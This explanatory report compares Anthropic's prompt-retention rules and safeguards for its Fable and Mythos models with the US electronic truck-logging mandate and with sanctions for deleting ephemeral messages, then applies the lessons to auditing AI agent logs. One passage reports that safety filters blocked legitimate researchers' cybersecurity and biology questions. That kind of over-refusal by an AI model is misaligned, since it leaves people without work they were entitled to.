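Anthropic confirmed the plan on 1 September under the name Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The system wasn't ready, so Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 in the meantime. This went further than EFS because nobody had to keep a copy. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that on the same day Anthropic cut the price of reusing already processed text by 75% and announced improvements to its other safeguards.

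### The position in November and December 2026

Anthropic designated Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as Covered Models on 9 November, so the default rule applied to them too. EFS entered public beta later that month on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry still to come. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) covered the beta a day later.

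In December, a business's options for Fable 5.2 depended on whether Anthropic or its cloud platform considered it eligible.

| Business customer | What happens to its prompts and outputs |
|---|---|
| On standard terms | Anthropic or the cloud platform keeps them for at least 30 days |
| Eligible for interim ZDR | Nobody has to keep them; Anthropic's checks on live traffic continue |
| Using EFS with its own storage | The customer keeps them for automated safety monitoring |

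The interim arrangement covers customers' use of the Fable models in their own internal business applications. Anthropic describes it as time-limited and may change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse. The current version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the 30-day rule to every ZDR organisation that hasn't received a notice of eligibility. A small firm that Anthropic doesn't select must therefore still choose, as in June, between accepting storage and using an older model.

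### Did competition defeat the rule?

Customers' objections seem more likely than OpenAI's commitment to have started Anthropic's change, although the dates suggest pressure from OpenAI. Anthropic warned about rivals on 14 August, OpenAI made its commitment on 19 August, and Anthropic announced the exemption on 1 September. But Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important, which it could hardly have done in the 13 days after OpenAI's commitment. The commitment more likely affected the timing of the change, or persuaded Anthropic to offer ZDR before EFS was ready.

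Invented figures can illustrate Anthropic's warning. Suppose two providers each earn $100 million a year from customers who strongly prefer no storage. If both providers require storage, most of these customers will probably stay, because no other company sells models as good. If only one requires it, the other can offer them an equally strong model without storage, and the stricter provider could lose most of the $100 million. Each may therefore avoid a rule that it would accept if it were sure the other would adopt it too. Even a joint rule wouldn't cover customers who download an open model and run it on their own machines. According to ai.rud.is, one such model, GLM 5.3, is as capable as Mythos 5.

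The interim exemption is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that retention was essential. One explanation is that the eligible customers were low-risk. A criminal who opens an account under a false name would be unlikely to qualify, and the exemption covered only internal use. But the announcement of the exemption also stressed the theft of enterprise credentials, and a thief using an exempt bank's key would have been harder to detect while the exemption lasted. Anthropic apparently judged that it could tolerate this risk for a few months, or that losing the customers would be worse.

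The rule's effect on sales is impossible to isolate. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks of its first month, so low use in June is weak evidence about the effect of retention. Its other safeguards also put people off. Anthropic blocked some questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry or passed them to an older model, and legitimate researchers complained that the filters caught their questions too. Price was another obstacle. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* treats price and retention as the two big issues in the September launch. Anthropic changed the price, the safeguards and the retention terms on the same day, so nobody could tell from a later rise in sales which change had won customers back. The decisions by Microsoft and the ARC Prize Foundation are better evidence because both concerned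 storage specifically, but they are only two organisations.

Despite competition, 30 days of storage is still the default for every Covered Model. Competition seems to have given large customers more say over who holds the record, and many of them may never have wanted it to disappear. Wells Fargo said in Anthropic's announcement that EFS met its request for logs in an environment and under encryption keys that the bank manages. The payments company Stripe looked forward to keeping conversation logs in its own cloud storage, and the financial technology firm FIS looked forward to having safety alerts sent to its security team. Anthropic chose these statements, and a company that wanted no logs at all would have had little reason to supply one. Still, they show that some customers who resisted Anthropic keeping a copy were willing to keep their own.

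## What did mandatory electronic logs in trucking achieve?

Businesses that disliked Anthropic's retention rule could use an older model or another provider. American truckers had no such choice when the federal government began requiring most of them to install an electronic logging device (ELD) in December 2017. An ELD connects to a truck's engine and records driving time so that inspectors can enforce limits on working hours. The mandate is almost nine years old, so its effects on drivers, trucking companies and device makers are easier to see than the effects of any rule on AI records.

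### From paper logbooks to engine data

US law limits truck drivers' hours because inspectors cannot test for tiredness as they can for alcohol. A driver may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour period and must then take at least 10 hours off. Drivers generally must also stop driving after working 60 hours in seven days or 70 in eight.

Many long-haul drivers are paid by the mile, so these limits can cost them income. With a paper logbook, they could easily get around the limits. A driver who had been driving since 5 a.m. could write that he had slept until 9, and an inspector would have needed something like a fuel receipt to prove otherwise. *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) mentions that logbooks were nicknamed "comic books" and cites surveys in which 40% to 75% of drivers admitted breaking the rules, depending on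 how the survey defined a violation.

An electronic logging device (ELD) takes driving time from the engine's control module. It also records whether the engine is running, the time and the truck's approximate location, and it sends the data to an inspector during a roadside check. A driver can't log a 200-mile drive as sleep unless someone alters the data or logs the driving under another driver's name.

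Engine data can't show what a driver did while the truck stood still, so drivers still enter whether they were loading freight, which counts as work, or resting. In its final rule on the devices, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA, 2015) therefore required carriers, the companies that operate the trucks, to keep up to eight supporting documents for each driver's working day, such as receipts and payroll records. Carriers must store these and the logs for six months. Drivers and carriers can make limited corrections to a log, but the rule forbids any change to the device's original record.

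### Two lawsuits over the mandate

FMCSA first tried a narrower rule in 2010, which would have required only carriers with more than 10% noncompliance in a single review to put recorders in their whole fleets for two years (Midpage, *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Ass'n v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration*, 2011). Three drivers and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who run their own trucks, challenged the rule. A federal appeals court struck it down in August 2011 because the law required FMCSA to consider how to stop carriers from using the recorders to harass drivers, and the agency hadn't done so.

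A dispatcher can harass a driver with just a phone call. If the dispatcher sees on a screen that the driver has two legal hours left, he could wake the driver and tell him to use them, however tired the driver is.

In 2012 Congress ordered regulators to require electronic logging devices (ELDs) in most interstate trucks and to consider privacy and harassment. The 2015 rule made it an offence for a carrier to use ELD data to push a driver into driving while ill, tired or beyond the legal limit on hours. It also gave drivers a complaint procedure and required a mute function so that messages wouldn't disturb them in the sleeper berth. The rule exempted trucks from before model year 2000 and drivers who used paper logs on no more than eight days in any 30.

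OOIDA sued again and lost in October 2016, according to Justia's *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016). It argued, among other things, that the rule allowed devices that weren't entirely automatic and that inspecting the data without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Midpage reports that the court rejected the Fourth Amendment argument because trucking is a "pervasively regulated" industry and the inspections cover only limited records. Enforcement began on 18 December 2017, and penalties rose on 1 April 2018.

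### Small operators against large carriers

Less than three weeks before enforcement began, DiGiacomo (2017) told Congress on behalf of an association of small trucking companies that ELDs wouldn't do much for safety. OOIDA still takes that view. In comments to the Department of Transportation, reported in FreightWaves' *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours*, OOIDA didn't dispute that drivers now obey the hours limits more often, but said no data showed that ELDs reduce crashes. It also said small businesses had borne most of a $1.8 billion cost and had less money left for maintenance.

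That figure matches FMCSA's 2015 forecast of the rule's total annual cost, $1,836 million, but only $1,032 million of this was for new devices. Another $790 million was the cost of complying with the hours limits, which already applied to everyone. FMCSA also expected the devices to save $2,438 million a year in paperwork, far more than the $572 million it expected from fewer crashes. By FMCSA's figures, the mandate would have saved about $600 million a year more than it cost even if it prevented no crashes. OOIDA's objection therefore weakens the safety case for ELDs more than FMCSA's economic case, though drivers who filled out paper logs at home may never have noticed the savings.

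Drivers also object to the rigid 14-hour period, which keeps running while they wait at a warehouse. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that such delays cost drivers an average of $1,300 to $1,500 a year. Drivers could hide a three-hour wait in a paper log, but with an ELD they may run out of time in traffic, perhaps with no legal parking nearby. Opponents argue that this pressure makes tired drivers keep going when they would otherwise have stopped.

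The American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents large carriers, replies that the pressure comes from the limits on hours, not the device that records the hours. That is correct, but many drivers had coped with the limits only because nobody enforced them strictly. Livestock haulers, whose business depended on long trips, repeatedly persuaded Congress to exempt them from the ELD mandate.

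The American Trucking Associations defends electronic logging devices (ELDs) as an objective record and credits them with cutting hours violations by more than half. Its members also had less to lose from the mandate, because many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier and it put their smaller competitors under the same scrutiny. In *Don't turn back the ELD clock*, Heller (2026) makes a more modest case on behalf of the Truckload Carriers Association. He calls ELDs compliance devices and says any safety benefit comes from the hours limits themselves.

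### Fewer hours violations, more unsafe driving

The best evidence on the mandate's effects is Scott, Balthrop and Miller's *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (2021), which used about four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Their early results, which they summarised in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, differed sharply by carrier size.

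| Carrier | Inspections that found an intentional hours violation | Unsafe-driving violations, 2017 to 2018 | Crashes, 2017 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One truck | Fell from 10.6% to 6.0% | +43.4% | +11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | Fell | +18.6% | Similar rise |
| Large carriers | Few before, little change | +6.5% | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

The large carriers serve as a comparison because the mandate hardly affected them. Anything that changed for all truckers in 2018, such as the weather or the amount of freight, should show up in their figures too. If unsafe-driving violations would have risen by 6.5% anyway, the extra rise for single-truck carriers is

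1.434 / 1.065 − 1 ≈ 35%.

The final study, which used eight large carriers as its comparison group, produced a smaller figure. The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports that after the mandate, single-truck carriers had 43% fewer violations of driving-hours rules but 26% more violations for speeding, following too closely and similar offences.

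Scott and his colleagues explain this as "offense displacement", a criminology term for when offenders switch to something that nobody is watching as closely. Suppose a driver used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours, averaging 60 miles an hour. If an ELD holds him to 11 hours, he has to average more than 65 to earn the same money. The device records his hours, but under the rule it isn't used to police his speed.

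The evidence on crashes is weaker. The paper concludes only that small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to those of large carriers and may have risen. In the University of Arkansas press release *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, Balthrop went further, saying the increase in unsafe driving had probably caused more accidents. The researchers adjusted for freight volumes and the number of registered carriers, but if small carriers drove extra miles that those figures missed, they would have had more crashes anyway. The data also end five months after strict enforcement began, so they would miss any later shift to safer driving.

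Some earlier studies had found that ELDs reduced crashes, but they looked at fleets that installed the devices by choice. A company that volunteers for closer monitoring may also train its drivers better.

OOIDA welcomed the finding on crashes with some caution. According to Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals*, OOIDA's research foundation worried that safety campaigners would use the same study to demand devices that limit trucks' speed. Those devices would stop drivers from making up for lost hours by driving faster, and might lead them to find another way to do it.

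Supply Chain Dive reports that across all carriers, the share of inspections that found an hours violation fell from 6% before the mandate to 2.5% under strict enforcement. These figures include only the violations that inspectors detected. A driver who works 16 hours but alters the log convincingly is counted as compliant, so part of any later improvement could come from better concealment.

### Why the death toll doesn't settle it

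FreightWaves reported that fatal crashes involving large trucks per 100 million truck miles rose by 5.4% between 2016 and 2020. This doesn't show that the mandate failed, because the effect FMCSA predicted was too small to see in national totals. FMCSA expected ELDs to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Crashes involving large trucks killed 4,761 people in 2017, so preventing 26 deaths would have reduced the total by only about 0.5%.

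Fatal crashes were also rising before the mandate. The Congressional Research Service found that fatal crashes involving large trucks and buses increased by 40% from 2009 to 2017, partly because the recession had reduced traffic at the start of that period. If other causes alone would have raised the fatal crash rate by 6% between 2016 and 2020, then a rise of 5.4% would mean that ELDs had saved as many lives as FMCSA promised. If the rate would otherwise have stayed level, the devices might have raised it. National totals can't distinguish between these cases, so it is more useful to compare carriers that the mandate affected with those it didn't.

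### The market for editable logs

Once carriers had to have a device, those that wanted to break the hours limits needed one that would let them change the log. They could find one because FMCSA let makers certify that their own devices met the rules. The agency historically listed devices without testing them or inspecting their software (Lockridge, 2025, *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System*). By October 2025, its register listed 1,133 devices.

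In FreightWaves' *ELD loopholes fueling fraud, driving good carriers out of business, experts warn*, Joshua Kreyer, a manager at an Illinois carrier, said a manufacturer had once quoted him $500 a truck for a version of its device that let drivers fully edit their logs. Zach Meiborg, who runs a trucking company, estimated that a carrier that obeys the law loses $1,000 a month on each truck, while one that cheats makes $2,000. If both men are right, cheating is worth $3,000 a month per truck, and a carrier would recover the $500 in about five days.

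Meiborg also said that cheating fleets run each truck up to 5,000 miles a week. At 60 miles an hour, that takes about 83 hours of driving, more than one driver can legally do. His figures are estimates by a competitor who would gain from a crackdown. Kreyer's employer belongs to Meiborg's group, so the two are not independent sources. Kreyer's claim that at least 30% of trucks break the rules is especially hard to check.

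Carriers and ELD providers have found several ways to falsify a log without tampering with the engine. After a truck hit a bus in 2022, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the carrier Triton Logistics had invented co-drivers. A driver who ran out of hours would stop and phone the office, where staff logged him out and logged in a "new" driver so that he could drive on. The device correctly recorded that the truck was moving but attributed the driving to someone who wasn't there.

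Other carriers get help falsifying their logs from the company that supplies the ELD. When FMCSA took action against a large group of devices in November 2026, it alleged that some providers ran a support line that carriers could call to erase driving time and create false rest periods while the truck was on the road. Other providers uploaded falsified logs during the roadside inspection. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, according to *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026).

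The impossible speeds appear when someone deletes driving time but leaves the locations unchanged. If a truck covers 650 miles in ten hours and half of the driving time is deleted, the log shows 650 miles in five hours, or 130 miles an hour. A more careful provider would alter the locations too. Jeremy Disbrow of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), a group of truck inspectors, said that tampered ELDs "usually look perfect" and that many providers also change shipping papers to match.

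A carrier that illegally edits its logs has good reason to want no record of the edits. Dave Moss, a safety specialist, told FreightWaves that he had resigned from a company whose own ELD software produced reports of its illegal edits. He expected that after any crash, even one the driver hadn't caused, the other side's lawyer would find those reports and ruin the company. A compliant ELD keeps the original entry when a log is edited, which preserves evidence of cheating, so Moss's employer would have been safer with a device that didn't keep it.

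Overdrive's *Electronic Logging Devices* reported that in August 2026 the team behind a revoked ELD described "huge" demand from carriers for cheating services. That October, FMCSA staff and Illinois police watched a driver phone a provider and have his hours reset. Overdrive also reported that an Indiana fleet accused of cheating had recently passed an FMCSA audit. The fleet's owner denies the allegations.

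### Revocations and returns

FMCSA can revoke a device's registration, but until recently the provider could register it again. Meiborg said that providers copied their code and opened under a new name within a week. *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (Wilkens, 2026) reports that researchers at a freight industry association found that dozens of registered devices may run on the same software, so a fault in one device can remain in the others after FMCSA removes that device.

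In December 2025, FMCSA announced a new process for vetting electronic logging devices (ELDs). According to FreightWaves' *FMCSA overhauls vetting of truckers’ ELDs*, staff now check each applicant's contact details, specifications and pictures of the device, and compare the application with lists of revoked products. They then approve the application, deny it, ask for more information or review it further. This should catch a provider that reapplies with the same paperwork, but FMCSA still doesn't test devices in a laboratory or on the road. Canada, by contrast, requires an approved outside body to certify them.

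On 1 April 2026, the CVSA began requiring inspectors to take drivers out of service if they find a log falsified through tampering. Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026) explains that inspectors check whether they can still work out roughly when the driver drove and rested. If they can't, they treat the log as tampered with, and the driver can face a mandatory ten-hour stop. Inspectors don't have to prove that the driver drove for more than 11 hours, which would be impossible if the tampering had worked.

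A ten-hour stop is a weak deterrent if inspectors seldom detect tampering. In an invented example, inspectors check a truck once every four months and recognise a tampered log one time in five, so the monthly chance of detection is 5%. If the stop costs the carrier $1,500, the expected cost is $75 a month, compared with a monthly gain of $3,000 on Meiborg's estimate. The carrier would also risk a worse safety score, which can lose it customers, but the total loss from each detection would have to exceed $60,000 to make cheating unprofitable.

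On 12 November 2026 FMCSA removed 133 ELDs from its register, the most it had ever removed at once. It revoked 121 of them, and the providers withdrew the other 12. Honest carriers of every size lose business to those that cheat, and both ATA and OOIDA supported the removals (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals*), although they still disagree about whether ELDs make roads safer.

Within a week, one of the revoked devices, Forza, was back on the register. Overdrive had calculated that 56% of the year's revocations involved makers with more than one device. Without an outside test, a carrier can't easily tell whether a returning device has been repaired or only renamed. A return doesn't prove that the new vetting failed, because the provider may have corrected a real fault, and FMCSA had reinstated another device in February.

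When FMCSA revoked nine devices in February 2026, carriers that used them had to switch to paper logs immediately and had about two months to install a replacement. During that time, a carrier that had chosen its ELD in order to cheat could still cheat by falsifying its paper logs.

FMCSA has resisted a wider return to paper logs. CDLLife's *FMCSA weighs request to allow truckers to use paper logs* (2026) described a drivers' group's request to let any professional driver opt out of ELDs. The agency refused it in September. Lockridge's *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (2026) reports that ATA has since published a plan for independent certification and closer oversight of ELD providers. OOIDA also wants rigorous certification.

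FMCSA has been working on changes to the ELD rule since 2022. It first planned to publish a proposal in May 2026, and Trucksafe, a compliance consultancy, later reported a November target. Overdrive's ELD coverage up to 3 December mentions no proposal, so the agency seems to have missed that date too.

Some evidence links tampering with electronic logs to more crashes. *CVSA study links ELD tampering to nearly 56% higher crash rate* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA) compared carriers cited for tampering with other carriers. The study uses results from the alliance's annual inspection campaign, according to *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026). Long hours may explain part of the difference, but carriers that falsify logs may also neglect their brakes or hire less experienced drivers, so the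 result is more useful for deciding which carriers to inspect than for estimating how many crashes accurate logs would prevent.

### What carries over to AI logs

Truck logs are easier to design and check than AI logs, such as the home insurer's record of how its agent refused a claim.

| | Truck log | AI log |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | Driving time, with a legal limit of 11 hours | Prompts, searches, drafts and approvals, often with no numerical limit |
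| Independent signal | The engine | Usage and billing data, if another company runs the model |
| Routine checks | Millions of roadside inspections a year | Often none before a complaint |
| Private content | Times and places | Possibly health, money and family |

A roadside inspector only has to compare the hours driven with the 11-hour limit. The insurer's investigator has to find out which policy the agent retrieved and whether the refusal was justified, and can't determine that from a single number. A regulator could choose something countable, such as whether a person approved every refusal, but should then expect the kind of displacement Scott and his colleagues found. Claims handlers under pressure might approve each refusal in two seconds, and the log would still show perfect compliance.

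For an AI system, the closest equivalent to a truck's engine signal is the model provider's bill. If the bill shows 10,000 model calls in March and the insurer's own log contains 9,200, an auditor can ask about the other 800, as an inspector would ask about a truck that travelled at 130 miles an hour. This check works only if the provider has no reason to help the insurer hide calls. It also fails if the insurer runs an open model on its own machines, because the insurer then controls both the call count and the log. Even a perfect match would show only that the log contains every call, just as Triton's engine data showed that the truck had moved but not who was driving it.

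Inspections could carry over more easily. Suppose an insurer has deleted its logs for 5% of refused claims. An inspector who picks 50 refusals at random and asks for the log of each has about a 92% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). The inspector would need a list of refusals that the insurer couldn't edit, perhaps compiled from the letters homeowners received. In the US, establishing a legal basis for the inspections might be harder than getting the list. The 2016 ruling allowed inspections without a warrant because trucking was already closely regulated and the records were limited. Insurance is closely regulated too, but many other businesses that use AI are not, and their logs reveal far more than a truck's position.

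Self-certification would probably be as weak for AI logs as it was for ELDs. Vendors depend on the deployers whose mistakes the logs might reveal, and a few deployers would pay extra for a way to edit them. Independent testing before sale could keep out the crudest products, but FMCSA's experience suggests that regulators would also have to check the software in use, because a provider can change logs remotely years after its device passes. A tamper-evident design would reveal such changes, but not entries that were false from the start, like Triton's invented co-drivers.

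Regulators could also borrow the CVSA's test for tampered logs. An insurer that couldn't reconstruct a refusal from its records would have to reconsider the claim, even if no one could prove the refusal was wrong. The insurer could then no longer avoid paying the homeowner by deleting the log.

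## Have courts and regulators been able to deter disappearing messages?

Most American companies can delete office chats until a lawsuit or investigation becomes foreseeable. Financial firms are an exception, because securities rules require them to keep business messages at all times. Courts and regulators have had to apply both rules to ephemeral messages, which an app deletes automatically after a set time. Those cases offer some evidence of how companies might treat AI prompts and agent logs that expire in the same way.

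### When deletion becomes spoliation

A party to a US civil case must preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit, or reasonably should. A company usually responds with a litigation hold, a notice to staff to keep relevant material and turn off automatic deletion. Losing or destroying evidence in breach of this duty is called spoliation.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence. It applies only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the evidence and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing messages. The harshest sanctions (an adverse inference, dismissal or a default judgment) require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The law firm Sidley describes an Ohio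 case in which the judge found that the loss of text messages was negligent and therefore applied the milder part of the rule.

Some federal courts used to be stricter about lost evidence. According to Logikcull, which sells software for managing legal evidence, a 2002 appeals court decision allowed severe sanctions for gross negligence and perhaps for ordinary negligence. Allman (2024), in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement*, dates the single national standard, which requires intent, to 1 December 2015. The committee that drafted it reasoned that a careless party may lose messages that help its case as easily as messages that hurt it. The committee also worried that fear of sanctions was making companies store far too much.

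The committee's first reason can be put as a calculation. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone learns of the deletion, that the messages would have hurt the company. Let *a* be the chance that the company deletes harmful messages and *b* the chance that it deletes harmless ones. After the deletion, the chance that the messages were harmful is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

A careless company deletes harmful and harmless messages equally often, so *a* equals *b* and the chance that the missing messages were harmful is still *p*. But if *p* is 30% and the company deletes 40% of harmful messages and only 5% of harmless ones, that chance rises to about 77%, and an adverse inference is reasonable.

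Intent is hard to prove when deletion is automatic, because someone may have turned the setting on years before the dispute, and the company destroys evidence simply by not turning it off.

### Google's 24-hour chats

Google made "off the record" the default for its internal chats in 2008. Ben Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* summarises a motion in which Texas and other states rely on the memo that announced the policy, because it mentioned the company's legal problems. The U.S. Department of Justice said in its own sanctions motion that each employee later controlled a "history" button. Google generally kept a chat for between 30 days and 18 months if history was on, and deleted it after 24 hours if history was off.

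Google told employees under a litigation hold to turn history on when they discussed relevant subjects, but left the decision to each of them. The Justice Department found that employees routinely moved sensitive conversations to chats with history off. Evidence in one case included a 2021 message in which the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked to turn off a group chat's history. Google continued the daily deletion while the department investigated and then sued it. It stopped on 8 February 2023, which a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) called the eve of the government's motion for sanctions. Google has denied mishandling evidence.

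Three federal judges considered Google's policy of deleting chats. One of them, James Donato, heard Epic Games's case over Google's app store. In March 2023, after a hearing with witnesses, he found that Google had meant to keep the chats out of the litigation. Ben Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* quotes his remedy, a "permissive adverse inference instruction", which let jurors decide whether to hold the missing chats against Google. The jury found for Epic that December, though nobody can tell how much the instruction affected the verdict. In a later order in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, Donato wrote that the trial had produced "even more troubling evidence" about employees, including the chief executive, who wrongly claimed that communications were privileged.

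In the government's case about internet search, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, but he imposed no sanction for the missing chats. He didn't need them to decide the case. BakerHostetler's *Antitrust Sanctions* (2024) points out that he dealt with the chats in the last three of the ruling's 286 pages. But he wrote that Google had trained its employees "rather effectively" not to create bad evidence, according to Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling a warning to companies about preserving evidence*, and he warned that the company might be less lucky next time.

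Three weeks after Mehta's ruling, Judge Leonie Brinkema left open the possibility of an adverse inference in the government's case against Google over advertising technology (Koenig, 2024, *Va. Ad Tech Judge Warns Google Over Chat Deletion*). In April 2025 she too found that Google had broken antitrust law. Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* quotes her view that Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable", but she considered sanctions unnecessary because the government had won anyway.

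Judges Mehta and Brinkema had a sensible reason not to impose sanctions, since a party that wins without the missing evidence has lost little. But their approach gives companies less reason not to delete. If the surviving evidence is strong, the company loses the case but faces no added penalty for the deletion. Sanctions matter mainly in close cases, and a company that deletes enough may turn a case it would have lost into a close one.

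The threat of sanctions probably changed Google's policy. The company had deleted chats daily through years of litigation, and it stopped within weeks of Donato's hearing, just before a second request for sanctions. Neither Mehta nor Brinkema had ruled yet. The change came about fifteen years after the memo, and other plaintiffs are still pursuing Google over what it deleted before the change.

### Executives on Signal

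Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google, sued Uber in 2017 for stealing trade secrets. Uber staff had used Wickr, an app that deletes messages. Judge William Alsup ruled that Waymo could tell the jury about this to explain gaps in its evidence, and that Uber could respond that Waymo used ephemeral messages too. The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, for Uber shares worth about $245 million, so the jury never decided how much weight to give the missing messages.

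The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, sued Amazon in September 2023. It alleged that executives had used the disappearing-message feature of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, from June 2019 until at least early 2022, even after the FTC told Amazon to preserve its communications. Amazon calls the claim baseless. It says it disclosed the use of Signal voluntarily and collected the surviving conversations from employees' phones.

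A recent Delaware ruling went further than any of the Google decisions. Shareholders of World Wrestling Entertainment (WWE) claim that its controlling owner, Vince McMahon, steered the company's sale to a friend. WWE's lawyers issued a legal hold in June 2022 covering allegations of sexual misconduct against McMahon, and another in January 2023 about the sale. Both notices mentioned instant messages and automatic deletion. Laster (2026), in *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation*, found that McMahon and other executives left automatic deletion on in Signal and even shortened the timers. The company's president, Nick Khan, set messages in one chat to delete after an hour on the day the Justice Department asked WWE for information.

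Nobody could recover the text of the chats, but a forensic examination of McMahon's devices showed who took part in each chat and whether anyone had changed its settings. Laster compared those changes with the main events of the sale and concluded that the executives had been at least reckless.

Delaware's version of Rule 37(e) allows an adverse inference for recklessness, which the federal rule does not. Laster presumed certain facts about McMahon and Khan to be true and required the defendants to disprove them with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than usual in civil cases. The trial was due to start less than two weeks later, on 8 June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *WWE Merger Trial Taken Off Calendar, Sparing McMahon for Now* (2026) reported that the trial was no longer on the court's schedule but gave no reason.

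Laster also held that the duty to preserve messages about the sale began by 31 August 2022, almost five months before the hold notice that named the sale. He reasoned that sophisticated parties expect lawsuits over mergers because such lawsuits are so common. *From Signal to ChatGPT* (Stuhlmiller and Guarnera, 2026) points out that a company can't rely on the date of its own hold notice or assume that sending the notice is enough.

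### Fines without a lawsuit

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires brokers to keep copies of their business communications for at least three years under Rule 17a-4, and it has a similar rule for investment advisers. When a banker discusses a trade on a personal WhatsApp account, the firm usually violates the rule because it has no copy. To prove a violation, the SEC doesn't have to show that anyone was suing the firm, that the message was incriminating or that an investor lost money.

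The SEC began a campaign against these "off-channel" messages in December 2021, when a JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay it $125 million. By late 2024 the agency had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties. Several firms admitted that supervisors responsible for enforcing the rule had broken it themselves. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported that Morgan Stanley had passed some of the cost on to its bankers, in individual penalties that reached more than $1 million.

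In January 2025, a week before the change of administration, the SEC announced about $63 million in penalties against another twelve firms. It announced no comparable batch during the rest of that year. In September 2024, two Republican commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had questioned whether any firm could comply perfectly and had called for a different approach. Uyeda led the agency for three months after the change of administration. The recordkeeping rule stayed in force, but firms had less reason to expect a large fine for breaking it.

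The Justice Department and the FTC have no such rule for ordinary companies, so they have tried to remove excuses for failing to keep messages. On 26 January 2024 they announced new wording for their preservation letters, merger inquiries and grand jury subpoenas. It states expressly that companies must preserve data from collaboration tools and ephemeral messaging apps. The agencies warned that failure to do so could lead to obstruction of justice charges. The new wording clarified an existing duty and didn't extend it to companies that weren't under investigation.

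The Justice Department's compliance criteria can influence companies before a subpoena arrives. Since March 2023, prosecutors deciding how to treat a company accused of a crime have asked which messaging channels its employees use, which deletion settings it chose and why, whether it can retrieve business messages from personal phones, and whether it has disciplined anyone who refused access. A company can't answer these questions well if it hasn't considered them beforehand. The criteria don't ban disappearing messages. The department's 2017 policy on foreign bribery did require companies seeking full credit for cooperation to prohibit apps that didn't retain messages, but in 2019 the department replaced that rule with a requirement for suitable guidance and controls.

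### Deletion as ordinary housekeeping

Companies can defend routine deletion on the grounds that old chats, like AI logs, can leak and that lawyers charge by the hour to read them. In 2005 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had shredded documents about its client Enron. The court said that document retention policies designed partly to keep information from others, including the government, are common, and that following a valid one is not wrongful in ordinary circumstances.

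Defending deletion as a normal retention policy becomes harder once a dispute begins. Some lawyers described Google's deletion that way, but Above the Law's *Maybe Dont Tweet That Destroying Evidence Subject to Lit Hold* (2024) replied that such policies are acceptable only until a company contemplates litigation. It cited Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who noted that Google had kept deleting messages for two years after the litigation hold. The defence was even weaker at WWE, because Signal keeps messages indefinitely unless someone changes the setting.

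Large companies also spend less time free of legal disputes than the defence implies. Google was in disputes with governments, competitors and customers almost continuously, so a policy that was lawful only between disputes was hardly ever lawful for all of its chats. A small manufacturer that is sued once in ten years could lawfully follow the same policy for most of that decade.

### Which duty changed behaviour?

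| | Duty that begins with a dispute | Standing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | When a lawsuit is foreseeable | When someone sends the message |
| What the accuser must show | Relevant evidence is gone, reasonable steps would have saved it, and its loss did harm | A required record is missing |
| Penalty | From a small remedy to losing the case | Usually a fine |
| Best evidence of an effect | Google stopped its daily deletion in 2023 | Firms paid fines, tightened controls and penalised staff |
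| Main gap | Evidence deleted before the dispute | Messages on apps the employer can't see |

The standing duty to keep records seems to have changed more companies' behaviour than sanctions for spoliation have, but only after the SEC started fining firms. Before then, bankers and their managers texted freely even though the rule was decades old. The SEC fined firms that were not being sued, and some employers passed the cost on to the people who sent the messages. Courts can sanction a company for spoliation only if an opponent sues, discovers the deletion and persuades a judge that it mattered.

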